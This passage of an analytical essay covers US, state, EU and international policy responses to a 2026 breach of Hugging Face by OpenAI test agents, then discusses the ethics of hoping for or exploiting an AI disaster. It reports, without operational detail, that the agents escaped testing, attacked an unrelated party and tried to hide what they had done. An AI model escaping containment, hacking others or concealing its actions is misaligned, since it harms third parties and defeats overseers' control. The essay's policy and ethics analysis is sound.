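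On 10 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and sent OpenAI 16 questions. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

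By then OpenAI was itself asking for regulation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that on 9 September OpenAI urged congressional offices to pass basic AI safety legislation, and published a plan that included lobbying for mandatory national requirements. If Bores is right about the company's earlier lobbying in New York, this was a considerable change. A national law might also free OpenAI from stricter state laws, which could be part of its motive.

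### The companies slow down

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company with access to its systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar.

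Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots had filed an antitrust lawsuit, arguing that the companies had illegally coordinated to slow down. The suit may fail, but voluntary restraint carries a legal risk because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A law that slowed all the companies would not expose them to this risk.

OpenAI went further on 25 September, when it paused the training of its most capable models. Three days later, it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. These were real sacrifices, and the closest that the events of 2026 came to restraining frontier AI. But OpenAI could reverse either decision at any time, and by November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market.

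President Trump preferred to leave safety to the industry. Earlier in September he had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and on the 19th he promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. As Gan noted, the accord sets no limit on speed. Even so, signing it was a change for Trump, who had dismissed the danger a few weeks earlier.

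### What happened in the Senate

The most serious attempt at a federal law came from Senators Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September, negotiators wanted to legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care, and to let the government block unsafe models. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking those steps.

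The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, an issue that had held up the oil spill and data security bills. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards. The letter, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

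*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 15 September that none of the several other bills had a date for a vote. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had run out of time to act before the elections, regardless of how the public felt about AI.

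Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, requested it for the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, requested unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected.

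One senator objected to each of these bills, and nobody knows how the others would have voted, so headlines saying that the Senate had blocked the bills overstated what happened. Senators often request unanimous consent to draw attention to a bill, expecting an objection. But the procedure does work for uncontroversial bills. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, notes that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

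The bipartisan talks stalled at about the same time. Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would take up their bill before the election, and Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not yet agreed on it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents the day after Warner's attempt. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development and better monitoring of the models that companies use internally.

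Hawley wanted to make developers liable for the damage their systems do, summing this up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might already cover the breach, but that settling the question would take years of confusing litigation. He urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if it had not been careless. His proposal resembles the liability remedy in Tan's model.

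Several senators brought up China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, described the choice as "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted the premise and asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

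One witness described an event that could have been far more serious than the Hugging Face breach. An attacker in Mexico used an AI system to find a route towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey and to try thousands of passwords on it. The attack failed because the utility had changed its equipment's default passwords. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, said that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

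### What the states did

California was the only American government in Lau and colleagues' account to pass new laws in September specifically on evaluating AI for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. LaCasse explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits that the law covers.

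These laws are binding, but their direct duties fall mainly on the agency and the auditors. They have no kill-switch provision and don't limit what a company may train. They could matter a good deal later, because a government that wanted to approve models before release would need competent evaluators, and California will have some.

Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If granted, this would be a much stronger restriction than anything in California's laws. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, seeking an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

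### The elections and the position in early December

The elections of 3 November changed which party controls Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and had no opinion on whether AI agents could escape.

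The new Democratic majority is large but can't pass a law alone if President Trump opposes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Senate Republicans just to end debate on an ordinary bill. A law would need support from the kind of Republicans who sponsored AI bills in 2026, or from Trump himself.

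Democrats had not agreed on how to proceed either. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader. His opponent, Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee on AI, and Schumer had not said whether he did.

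In early December the outgoing Congress was still in session and had passed none of the AI safety bills. Some of its attention had shifted to Nvidia after a scandal over the chipmaker's chief executive and its sales to China. Members of both parties wanted stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill. Such controls might slow Chinese developers, but they do not address the risk of an American company losing control of its own agents.

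### Responses abroad

The European Union has the strongest powers of any government outside the United States and China. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

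Like the American pipeline regulator after the Colonial attack, the Commission could act because legislators had already given it authority, in this case through the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. But those powers may not cover this case. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) mentions lawyers who argue that the act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. The escapes happened during testing, so if the lawyers are right, the act has a gap similar to the one in California's law.

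International responses were weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts resemble the duty to notify that states accepted after Chernobyl, but they are voluntary.

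Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He can't force them to do so. By 8 September, however, the United States had already secured an agreement among the G20 economies on light-touch AI regulation, according to *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Of the five conditions for an international agreement, political alignment was again the most clearly missing.

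### Binding, voluntary and proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Under way before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding | Approved evaluators by 2028, registered auditors by 2029 | Yes |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding, but investigations only planned | Inspections, fines, limits on sale | Yes |
| White House review of new models | Voluntary | Companies submit models to the government | Yes |
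| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Slower development, evaluators with inside access | No |
| OpenAI's training pause | Voluntary | Halt announced on 25 September | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits | Partly |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing, shared alerts | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Emergency power to shut models down | The idea, yes |
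| FRONTIER Act with containment wording | Proposed | Rules on containing models | The bill, yes |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Proposed, talks stalled | Duty of care, power to block models | No |
| Kennedy's and Warner's bills | Proposed, one senator objected to each | Kill switch; AI security | Unclear |
| Sanders's bill | Proposed | Ban on superintelligence, pause in development | No |
| UN framework | Proposed | Global risk management with oversight | Unclear |

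All the binding measures had begun before July. After the breach, only voluntary measures slowed any developer down, and those that would have forced companies to slow down or stop remained proposals.

### How far the breach caused the response

Part of the response would have come without the breach. In June, a month before it, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. By 1 July, the White House was in advanced talks with the companies about voluntary standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for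 the attack, the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator. The September accord grew at least partly out of this earlier work. California's legislators had introduced both of their bills in February 2025.

The export controls are especially strong evidence that governments can act on AI before it causes harm. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department imposed them after Amazon researchers found a way around a model's safeguards. The order barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A demonstration that hurt nobody had therefore led to frontier models being withdrawn within weeks. The government lifted the controls before the end of June, which shows that such interventions can be brief.

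The breach probably caused the AI Kill Switch Act to appear when it did, and Subramanyam's proposed wording clearly responded to it. Hawley's investigation and hearing were explicitly about the breach. The timing suggests that the other activity had a different cause. The rush of activity in the Senate began seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, in the week Coxon resigned. LaCasse reports that people with knowledge of the talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune told the news site Semafor that the resignation had largely motivated their bill.

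If this admission is accurate, one researcher's public warning did more to start what was then the most promising bill in Congress than an attack by 700 agents did. Krueger could cite this as support for his view that persuasion can achieve what people expect a disaster to achieve. But Congress is normally away for most of August, which may explain some of the delay, and anonymous sources can oversimplify their own motives.

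The two causes are also hard to separate. People had left AI companies with similar warnings in earlier years, but senators from both parties had not drafted a bill in response. When Coxon spoke, the public already had an example of agents escaping, and Anthropic provided another the next day. The coalition's letter cited both "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. Most plausibly, the breach made Coxon's warning believable, and the warning gave people a reason to revisit the breach. OpenAI paused training later still, after its agents had reached government websites, so the July attack only partly explains that pause too.

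### Why this tests the claim only in part

The claim is about an event that kills people or does great economic damage, and this event did neither. No bereaved parent wrote to the president, as one did after the elixir deaths. The victim was a technology company that recovered quickly and went on to work with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender", an argument for spreading capable AI more widely. OpenAI also wrote that advanced models must help defenders find weaknesses first. Both companies treated the incident as a reason to improve defences at least as much as a reason for restraint.

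The test is also unfinished. Further incidents, a famous resignation and a national election all came within four months, so nobody can say what effect the breach would have had on its own.

People who think warnings work can make a good case from this episode. Within ten weeks of an attack that hurt nobody, two leading developers promised to slow down, and one of them paused training. Members of both parties proposed giving the government power to shut models down. If so little harm led to this much, a ten-day blackout should lead to more. Sponsors of the failed bills can also reintroduce them after the next incident, with much of the drafting already done. And most participants in Engagious' groups had never heard of the attack until a moderator described it, so its influence on the public may have had much room to grow.

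These events also give good grounds for doubting that a moderate disaster would lead to stronger regulation. The warning was very clear: agents escaped from a test, attacked an unrelated party and tried to hide what they had done. Their own developer confirmed this, and nobody disputed that AI was responsible. Yet no government adopted a new binding limit on frontier AI, and the companies decided for themselves how much to slow down and for how long. By late September, further break-ins were being disclosed several times a month, and people get used to news that comes that often.

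A small event does seem able to put AI on the political agenda and change what companies do, as the optimists argue, but the pessimists seem right that this falls well short of passing a law. Neither side can safely extrapolate from the Hugging Face breach to a real disaster. Deaths would create pressure that the breach did not, but they would not by themselves settle whether a federal law should override California's, just as the *Deepwater Horizon* spill did not settle the disputes over offshore drilling.

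It is also early to call the response a failure, since only about four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first week of December. A law would come in March 2027 if Congress moved as fast as it did after the elixir deaths, and in December 2027 if it moved as fast as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to do all white-collar work by then.

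## The ethics of hoping for, permitting or using a disaster

Some people who expect a disaster to improve AI policy also say they want one. Whether they are wrong to want it depends partly on how it would affect the larger danger from AI, and partly on moral questions that evidence about laws and treaties can't settle.

### Six things a person might do

Suppose an engineer works for the company that makes the AI agent in the January blackout. She could do any of six things, which people often run together:

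- Predict the disaster: she tells friends that an AI agent will black out a power grid within two years.
- Hope for it: she would be glad, all things considered, if it happened.
- Relax her efforts to prevent it: she stops pressing for better tests, because the blackout will make her case for her.
- Knowingly allow it: she finds the fault that will cause the blackout and tells nobody.
- Cause it: she triggers the fault herself.
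- Use it: after a blackout she had no part in, she takes a draft law to a senator.

An honest prediction harms nobody and may lead people to prepare, but it can easily turn into complacency. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* says that its author had worried little about AI because a warning shot would surely come first.

Relaxing is harder to judge, since campaigners have limited time and must neglect something. One campaigner suggested online that people who expect a policy window should keep finished proposals in reserve and avoid using up their credibility too early. This seems reasonable if the lobbying they give up would have achieved little. Dropping work that would have made the smaller disaster less likely is much harder to defend, because other people then bear the risk. The engineer has less freedom to relax than a campaigner, because the people on the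 grid depend on her to do her job.

A person can prefer an early, small disaster to a late, large one without hoping for the small one, just as someone who would rather break an arm than their neck doesn't hope to break an arm.

### Sherman's hope and Elmore's refusal

John Sherman, a prize-winning journalist, has said openly that he hopes for a warning shot. He wanted "something bad" to happen soon, and for it to be "undeniable that AI caused it". According to the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, he became alarmed after reading about the danger of extinction from AI and started a podcast about it in late 2023. He has since left that job. Stuart Russell told the story of the company head who pinned his hopes on a Chernobyl-scale disaster on Sherman's podcast, For Humanity (2025).

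Sherman did not ask for deaths. "Something bad" could mean a stock exchange that crashes for a day, and half of his wish is about attribution. But he set no upper limit on the harm, and people who hope for a disaster can't control how large it will be.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, writes that she "will never hope for a disaster", because she is trying to prevent disasters. She calls such hopes callous and thinks they distract campaigners, who start looking for the bright side of their own failure. She adds that people need to understand the danger before a disaster happens, so campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not they expect one.

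Several readers thought Elmore had been unfair. One suggested that people could avoid the moral discomfort by hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", meaning moments when officials are paying attention. Another said she had attacked a weak version of the idea. Elmore answered that the only version she had heard was that a small disaster would create the political will to act, and that she wanted to confront people who had been "lazily hoping for violence".

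In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that taking pleasure in something evil is itself bad, even if the pleasure has no effects. By similar reasoning, hoping for a blackout may be bad even though the hope does not make one more likely. But people like Sherman want the law that would follow the disaster and would presumably be glad to get it some other way. To check, one can imagine that a strong law passes the evening before the blackout. Anyone who wanted the blackout only for the sake of the law should now want the engineers to prevent it. A person who still felt a little disappointed when the engineers succeeded would have reason to worry that they had wanted more than the law.

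### The expected-value argument

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. For them, accepting a disaster can be a matter of arithmetic. Let h be the number of people the disaster kills, H the number a larger catastrophe would kill, and r the amount by which the disaster lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The disaster saves r × H lives in expectation and costs h. It is therefore worth accepting only if

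r > h/H

Suppose the January blackout would kill 800 people, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Then h/H is one in ten million. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent, the blackout would only have to reduce it to just below 4.99999 per cent.

Nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe anywhere near that precisely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei's range alone is 1.5 million times as wide as the change that would justify the blackout. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, says anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

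Supporters of the argument can reply that precision doesn't matter, because almost any useful effect would be far larger than one in ten million. This is true, but a harmful effect could be just as large. Suppose the blackout will change the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and nobody knows in which direction. The table shows how the result depends on the odds that the blackout will reduce that chance.

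| Chance that the blackout lowers the danger | Expected change in the chance of catastrophe | Expected effect on lives, counting the 800 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Down 0.2 points | About 16 million saved |
| 51% | Down 0.02 points | About 1.6 million saved |
| 50% | None | 800 lost |
| 49% | Up 0.02 points | About 1.6 million lost |
| 40% | Up 0.2 points | About 16 million lost |

The 800 deaths affect the verdict only when the odds are almost exactly even, because the break-even point is 50.0005 per cent. Counting future generations would make H larger and bring the break-even point even closer to 50 per cent, but it would not show whether the odds for the blackout are above or below that point.

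The evidence does not settle whether a disaster would make people safer. The elixir sulfanilamide deaths led to a law that later protected Americans from thalidomide, but Sputnik led to more missiles, and in some models of a race, a frightening event makes states race harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) compares the hopeful view to inoculation, in which a small harm protects against a greater one. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War, for instance, to prevent another. But the Second World War would not have happened without the First, and the essay concludes that one harm usually makes the next more likely, with immune systems as an exception. It expects disasters to raise the risk of war, and war to speed up a race for advanced AI, as it did for nuclear weapons, but it treats the net effect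 of disasters as uncertain.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In a 2016 paper of that name, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds. In the first, a person has no reason to expect an act's distant effects to be good rather than bad, as when helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of later events. It seems fair to let such effects cancel out. In the second, there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. An AI disaster is clearly of the second kind. A consequentialist who treated its distant effects as cancelling out anyway would have only the 800 deaths left to weigh, and would reject the disaster.

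The harm h is also uncertain, because a disaster may not stay moderate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay cites a 2008 survey on global catastrophes, in which the median answers gave a 30 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic that killed more than a million people, a 10 per cent chance of one that killed more than a billion, and a 2 per cent chance of one that killed everyone. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that a pandemic that killed a million people would have about a one in three chance of killing a billion and a one in 15 chance of causing extinction. Someone who hoped for an epidemic with a million deaths would then be accepting at least 800 million deaths in expectation. On those figures, the epidemic would have to lower the chance of the larger catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points, instead of the roughly one in 8,000 needed if deaths stopped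 at a million.

The formula also compares the disaster with doing nothing, when it should compare it with the best alternative, such as a public campaign that might achieve part of the same reduction without killing anyone.

### Using people as a means

Many people would think it wrong to cause a blackout even if its benefits were certain to outweigh its harms. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that people must never treat others merely as a means. Someone who causes a blackout to frighten a legislature into regulating AI uses the patients whose ventilators stop, without their consent.

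A consequentialist can reply that the victims would have agreed to the risk beforehand. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that people should judge a social arrangement as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Someone in that position would have a one in ten million chance of dying in the blackout. If the blackout reliably cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, almost everyone would accept that risk for their own sake.

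The appeal to consent is a good reply, but it has a flaw in this case. People who would knowingly accept a blackout to get a law would also accept the law without the blackout. The disaster would help pass the law only because people don't yet believe in the danger. The argument therefore relies on the consent of imaginary, better-informed citizens, and the actual ones would probably be furious. David Krueger makes a similar point when he asks his readers to imagine explaining to the public that experts had let some of them die because the rest were too stupid to understand the risk. The risk would also be unequal, since a blackout would endanger people on ventilators far more than AI researchers.

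### Doing and allowing

Most people think it is worse to kill than to let die. Philippa Foot gave a well-known defence of this distinction in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas seems wrong, yet doctors with only enough of a drug for five patients may give it to them and let a sixth die. Foot explained the difference by saying that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them.

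On this view, triggering the fault is worse than staying silent about it. James Rachels disputed the distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who intends to do the same but instead watches his cousin slip, hit his head and drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

The engineer who says nothing resembles the second man in some respects. She knows about the fault, could easily report it, and wants the result, even if her motive is much better. But the example does not show that allowing harm is always as bad as doing it. Shelly Kagan, who himself rejects the distinction, pointed out in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a factor can matter in some cases and make no difference in others.

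Foot's distinction therefore does little to excuse the engineer. It helps people further from the harm, such as a legislator who spends a limited budget on hospitals instead of grid inspections. He allows some risk of a blackout, but he doesn't know that one will happen and doesn't want it to. Consequentialists, and probably many other people, would judge him by whether the hospitals were the better use of the money.

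### Double effect

Foot's title refers to another principle, which concerns intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the killing is not the aim. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

- The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
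- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Michael Walzer added that the person must try to minimise the harm, even if this means taking more risk or giving up some benefit. The usual example is two wartime bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while the other kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Most people think only the first attack is permissible.

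Suppose two governments face the same AI danger. The first orders companies to switch off every copy of a dangerous agent at once, knowing that some power grids and hospitals will fail and about 800 people will die. The second knows a blackout is coming and lets it kill 800 people so that the public will accept the same order. Both prevent the same catastrophe. The doctrine of double effect permits the first government to act if it has done what it can for the hospitals, but not the second, whose plan depends on the harm. The doctrine therefore does not rule out strict AI rules just because they will foreseeably harm some people.

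The second government could object that it never intended any deaths. It needed only a blackout and heavy news coverage, and would have been glad if everyone had survived. Jonathan Bennett made the same point in 1981 about the second bomber, who strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Warren Quinn instead asked whether someone deliberately involves people in a plan that depends on their involvement, whether or not the harm itself is useful. The second government does this to everyone on the grid, so on Quinn's version it still acts wrongly.

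Other critics doubt that the doctrine explains anything. Kagan considers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. People like to say that the soldier only foresees his own death, but they would say that someone who pushed him onto the grenade intended his death. The psychologist Joshua Knobe has found that people's moral judgements influence what they count as intended. Somebody who already approved of a useful disaster might therefore sincerely describe the harm to its victims as a side effect.

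Consequentialists go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joshua Greene among those who consider it irrational to refuse to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. The victims die under both governments' plans, so on this view people can use intentions to judge a government's character but not whether its policy was right.

One reason to care about intention survives this criticism. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel wrote that a person who aims at something evil has to let that aim guide their actions. If the victims start to escape, the plan requires stopping them. A government that switches off a dangerous agent has every reason to send generators to the hospitals, but one that wants the harm to serve as a warning has a reason to send them late. If 800 deaths don't move the public, that government also has a reason to want a bigger disaster.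 This should alarm consequentialists too, because the plan has no natural stopping point.

### Motives and trust

Merely hoping for a disaster can have bad effects on the person who hopes for it. A researcher who thinks a disaster would help may read a report of a near miss with less urgency, or find reasons to believe that a dangerous test is safe enough. People also tend to believe claims that make their own cause look necessary. The utilitarian R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people should mostly follow firm moral rules, because they are too ignorant and too prone to self-deception to calculate well in each case. A rule against welcoming disasters is a good candidate, given how little anyone knows about their effects.

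Trust may matter more, because after a real disaster officials will turn to people who warned about AI and will need to believe them. If those people had said they were hoping for a disaster, some of the public would wonder whether they had exaggerated the facts, ignored a warning or even helped cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the argument for welcoming smaller catastrophes without endorsing it, noted that this approach means treating the public as irrational and trying to exploit its biases. He thought there might be a moral case against such tactics in general, because they make it harder for people to find out what others really think.

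Consequentialists can reply that these are also consequences and should be counted with the rest. They could even hope for a disaster in private. Henry Sidgwick accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an act might be right in secret and wrong to recommend openly. But secrecy works badly in a movement that recruits in public, and hiding the hope would make its discovery more damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues against supporting disasters, even if its calculations favoured them, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. It recommends looking for improvements that those people could also support.

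### Using a disaster that has happened

Someone who uses a past disaster to argue for a law does not kill anyone as a means to that law, and staying silent would not save the victims. The doctrine of double effect and the distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore have little bearing. The ethics depend on whether the person is honest and whether frightened people get a fair chance to decide.

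*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, examines 15 crises and the disputes that followed about how serious each was, who was to blame and what should change. They use "exploitation" to mean the deliberate use of crisis language to change support for politicians or policies. Exploitation in this sense isn't necessarily wrong, and supporters of existing policy do it too. A company that calls a blackout a freak accident and a campaigner who calls it a warning are both trying to persuade the same audience. OpenAI and Hugging Face both used their breach to argue that defenders need capable AI.

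In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), Naomi Klein accuses supporters of free markets of repeatedly using wars, coups and natural disasters to introduce policies that voters would otherwise have resisted. She quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". One of her main examples is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where the state took over most of the public schools and turned many into charter schools, which private groups run with public money. Thousands of school employees lost their jobs while many residents were still living elsewhere.

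Friedman's advice is uncomfortably close to Chatham House's advice on AI treaties and to Kingdon's account of how laws pass. Having a proposal ready therefore can't be what makes it wrong to use a crisis. Good results don't settle whether it is right, either. The economists Douglas Harris and Matthew Larsen found that test scores and graduation rates in New Orleans rose considerably after the reforms, but many of the affected families had little say in them. Klein does not object to every use of a crisis. In *This Changes Everything* (2014), she hoped that climate change could become a "People's Shock", with pressure for change coming from ordinary people.

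A more useful test is whether the proposal addresses what went wrong. Walter Campbell of the FDA passed it in 1937, when he used the elixir deaths to show that no law required companies to test whether their medicines were poisonous. The American government failed it badly when it used the fear after 11 September to help argue for invading Iraq. Kefauver's use of thalidomide falls in between, because only part of his bill dealt with what had gone wrong.

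After the January blackout, a campaigner who wants to halt frontier AI could face the same difficulty. If the agent had misread a sensor, presenting the blackout as an attempted takeover would be dishonest. The campaigner could honestly say that restoring power took ten days, and that the developer did not understand its own product and was already training a more capable one. It would also be honest to admit having wanted the halt before the blackout, so that listeners could judge whether the event was evidence for it.

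Even honest proposals are risky when rushed, because a shock can make people more afraid without helping them understand the problem. One remedy is to give a law an expiry date, so that the legislature has to reconsider it when people are calmer. This doesn't always work. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in early 2006.

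People already accuse those who warn about AI of exploiting fear. In *Doom Trolling* (2026), from the television programme Amanpour and Company, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the AI companies' own warnings misleading. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Fortune (2026) criticised his announcement for including no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and for proposing no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "vagueposting". Researchers who leave a company may have legal reasons not to publish its emails, and a frightening statement can be accurate. But the criticism has some merit, because people can check a warning that comes with evidence and act on one that proposes a remedy.

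### Warnings without victims

If a harmless demonstration could persuade people as well as a disaster does, the case for accepting a disaster would fail on almost any moral view. The doctrine of double effect requires people to avoid the harm whenever they can get the same good without it, and a consequentialist would choose the demonstration because it would spare the 800 lives.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an everyday example. While living in Rome, its author ate at the local pizzeria several times a week, knowing it was unhealthy, until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, a type of fat. The author then changed diet almost at once. Seeing the number made the danger feel real, even though the author had not had a heart attack and had learned nothing new about pizza.

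People have also responded to AI risks when nobody was hurt. Engagious's focus groups took catastrophic risks more seriously after hearing about an attack that had hurt nobody, and in June 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic's newest models after researchers had only shown a way around a model's safeguards. But a legislator who watches an agent black out a simulated grid has no deaths to respond to, and may reason that the real grid is better protected.

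Fiction can also make a danger vivid. Steve Fuller, in an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, suggests imagining that catastrophes have already happened, as a substitute for real ones. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Surveys found that it changed viewers' opinions only slightly, so its effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the public.

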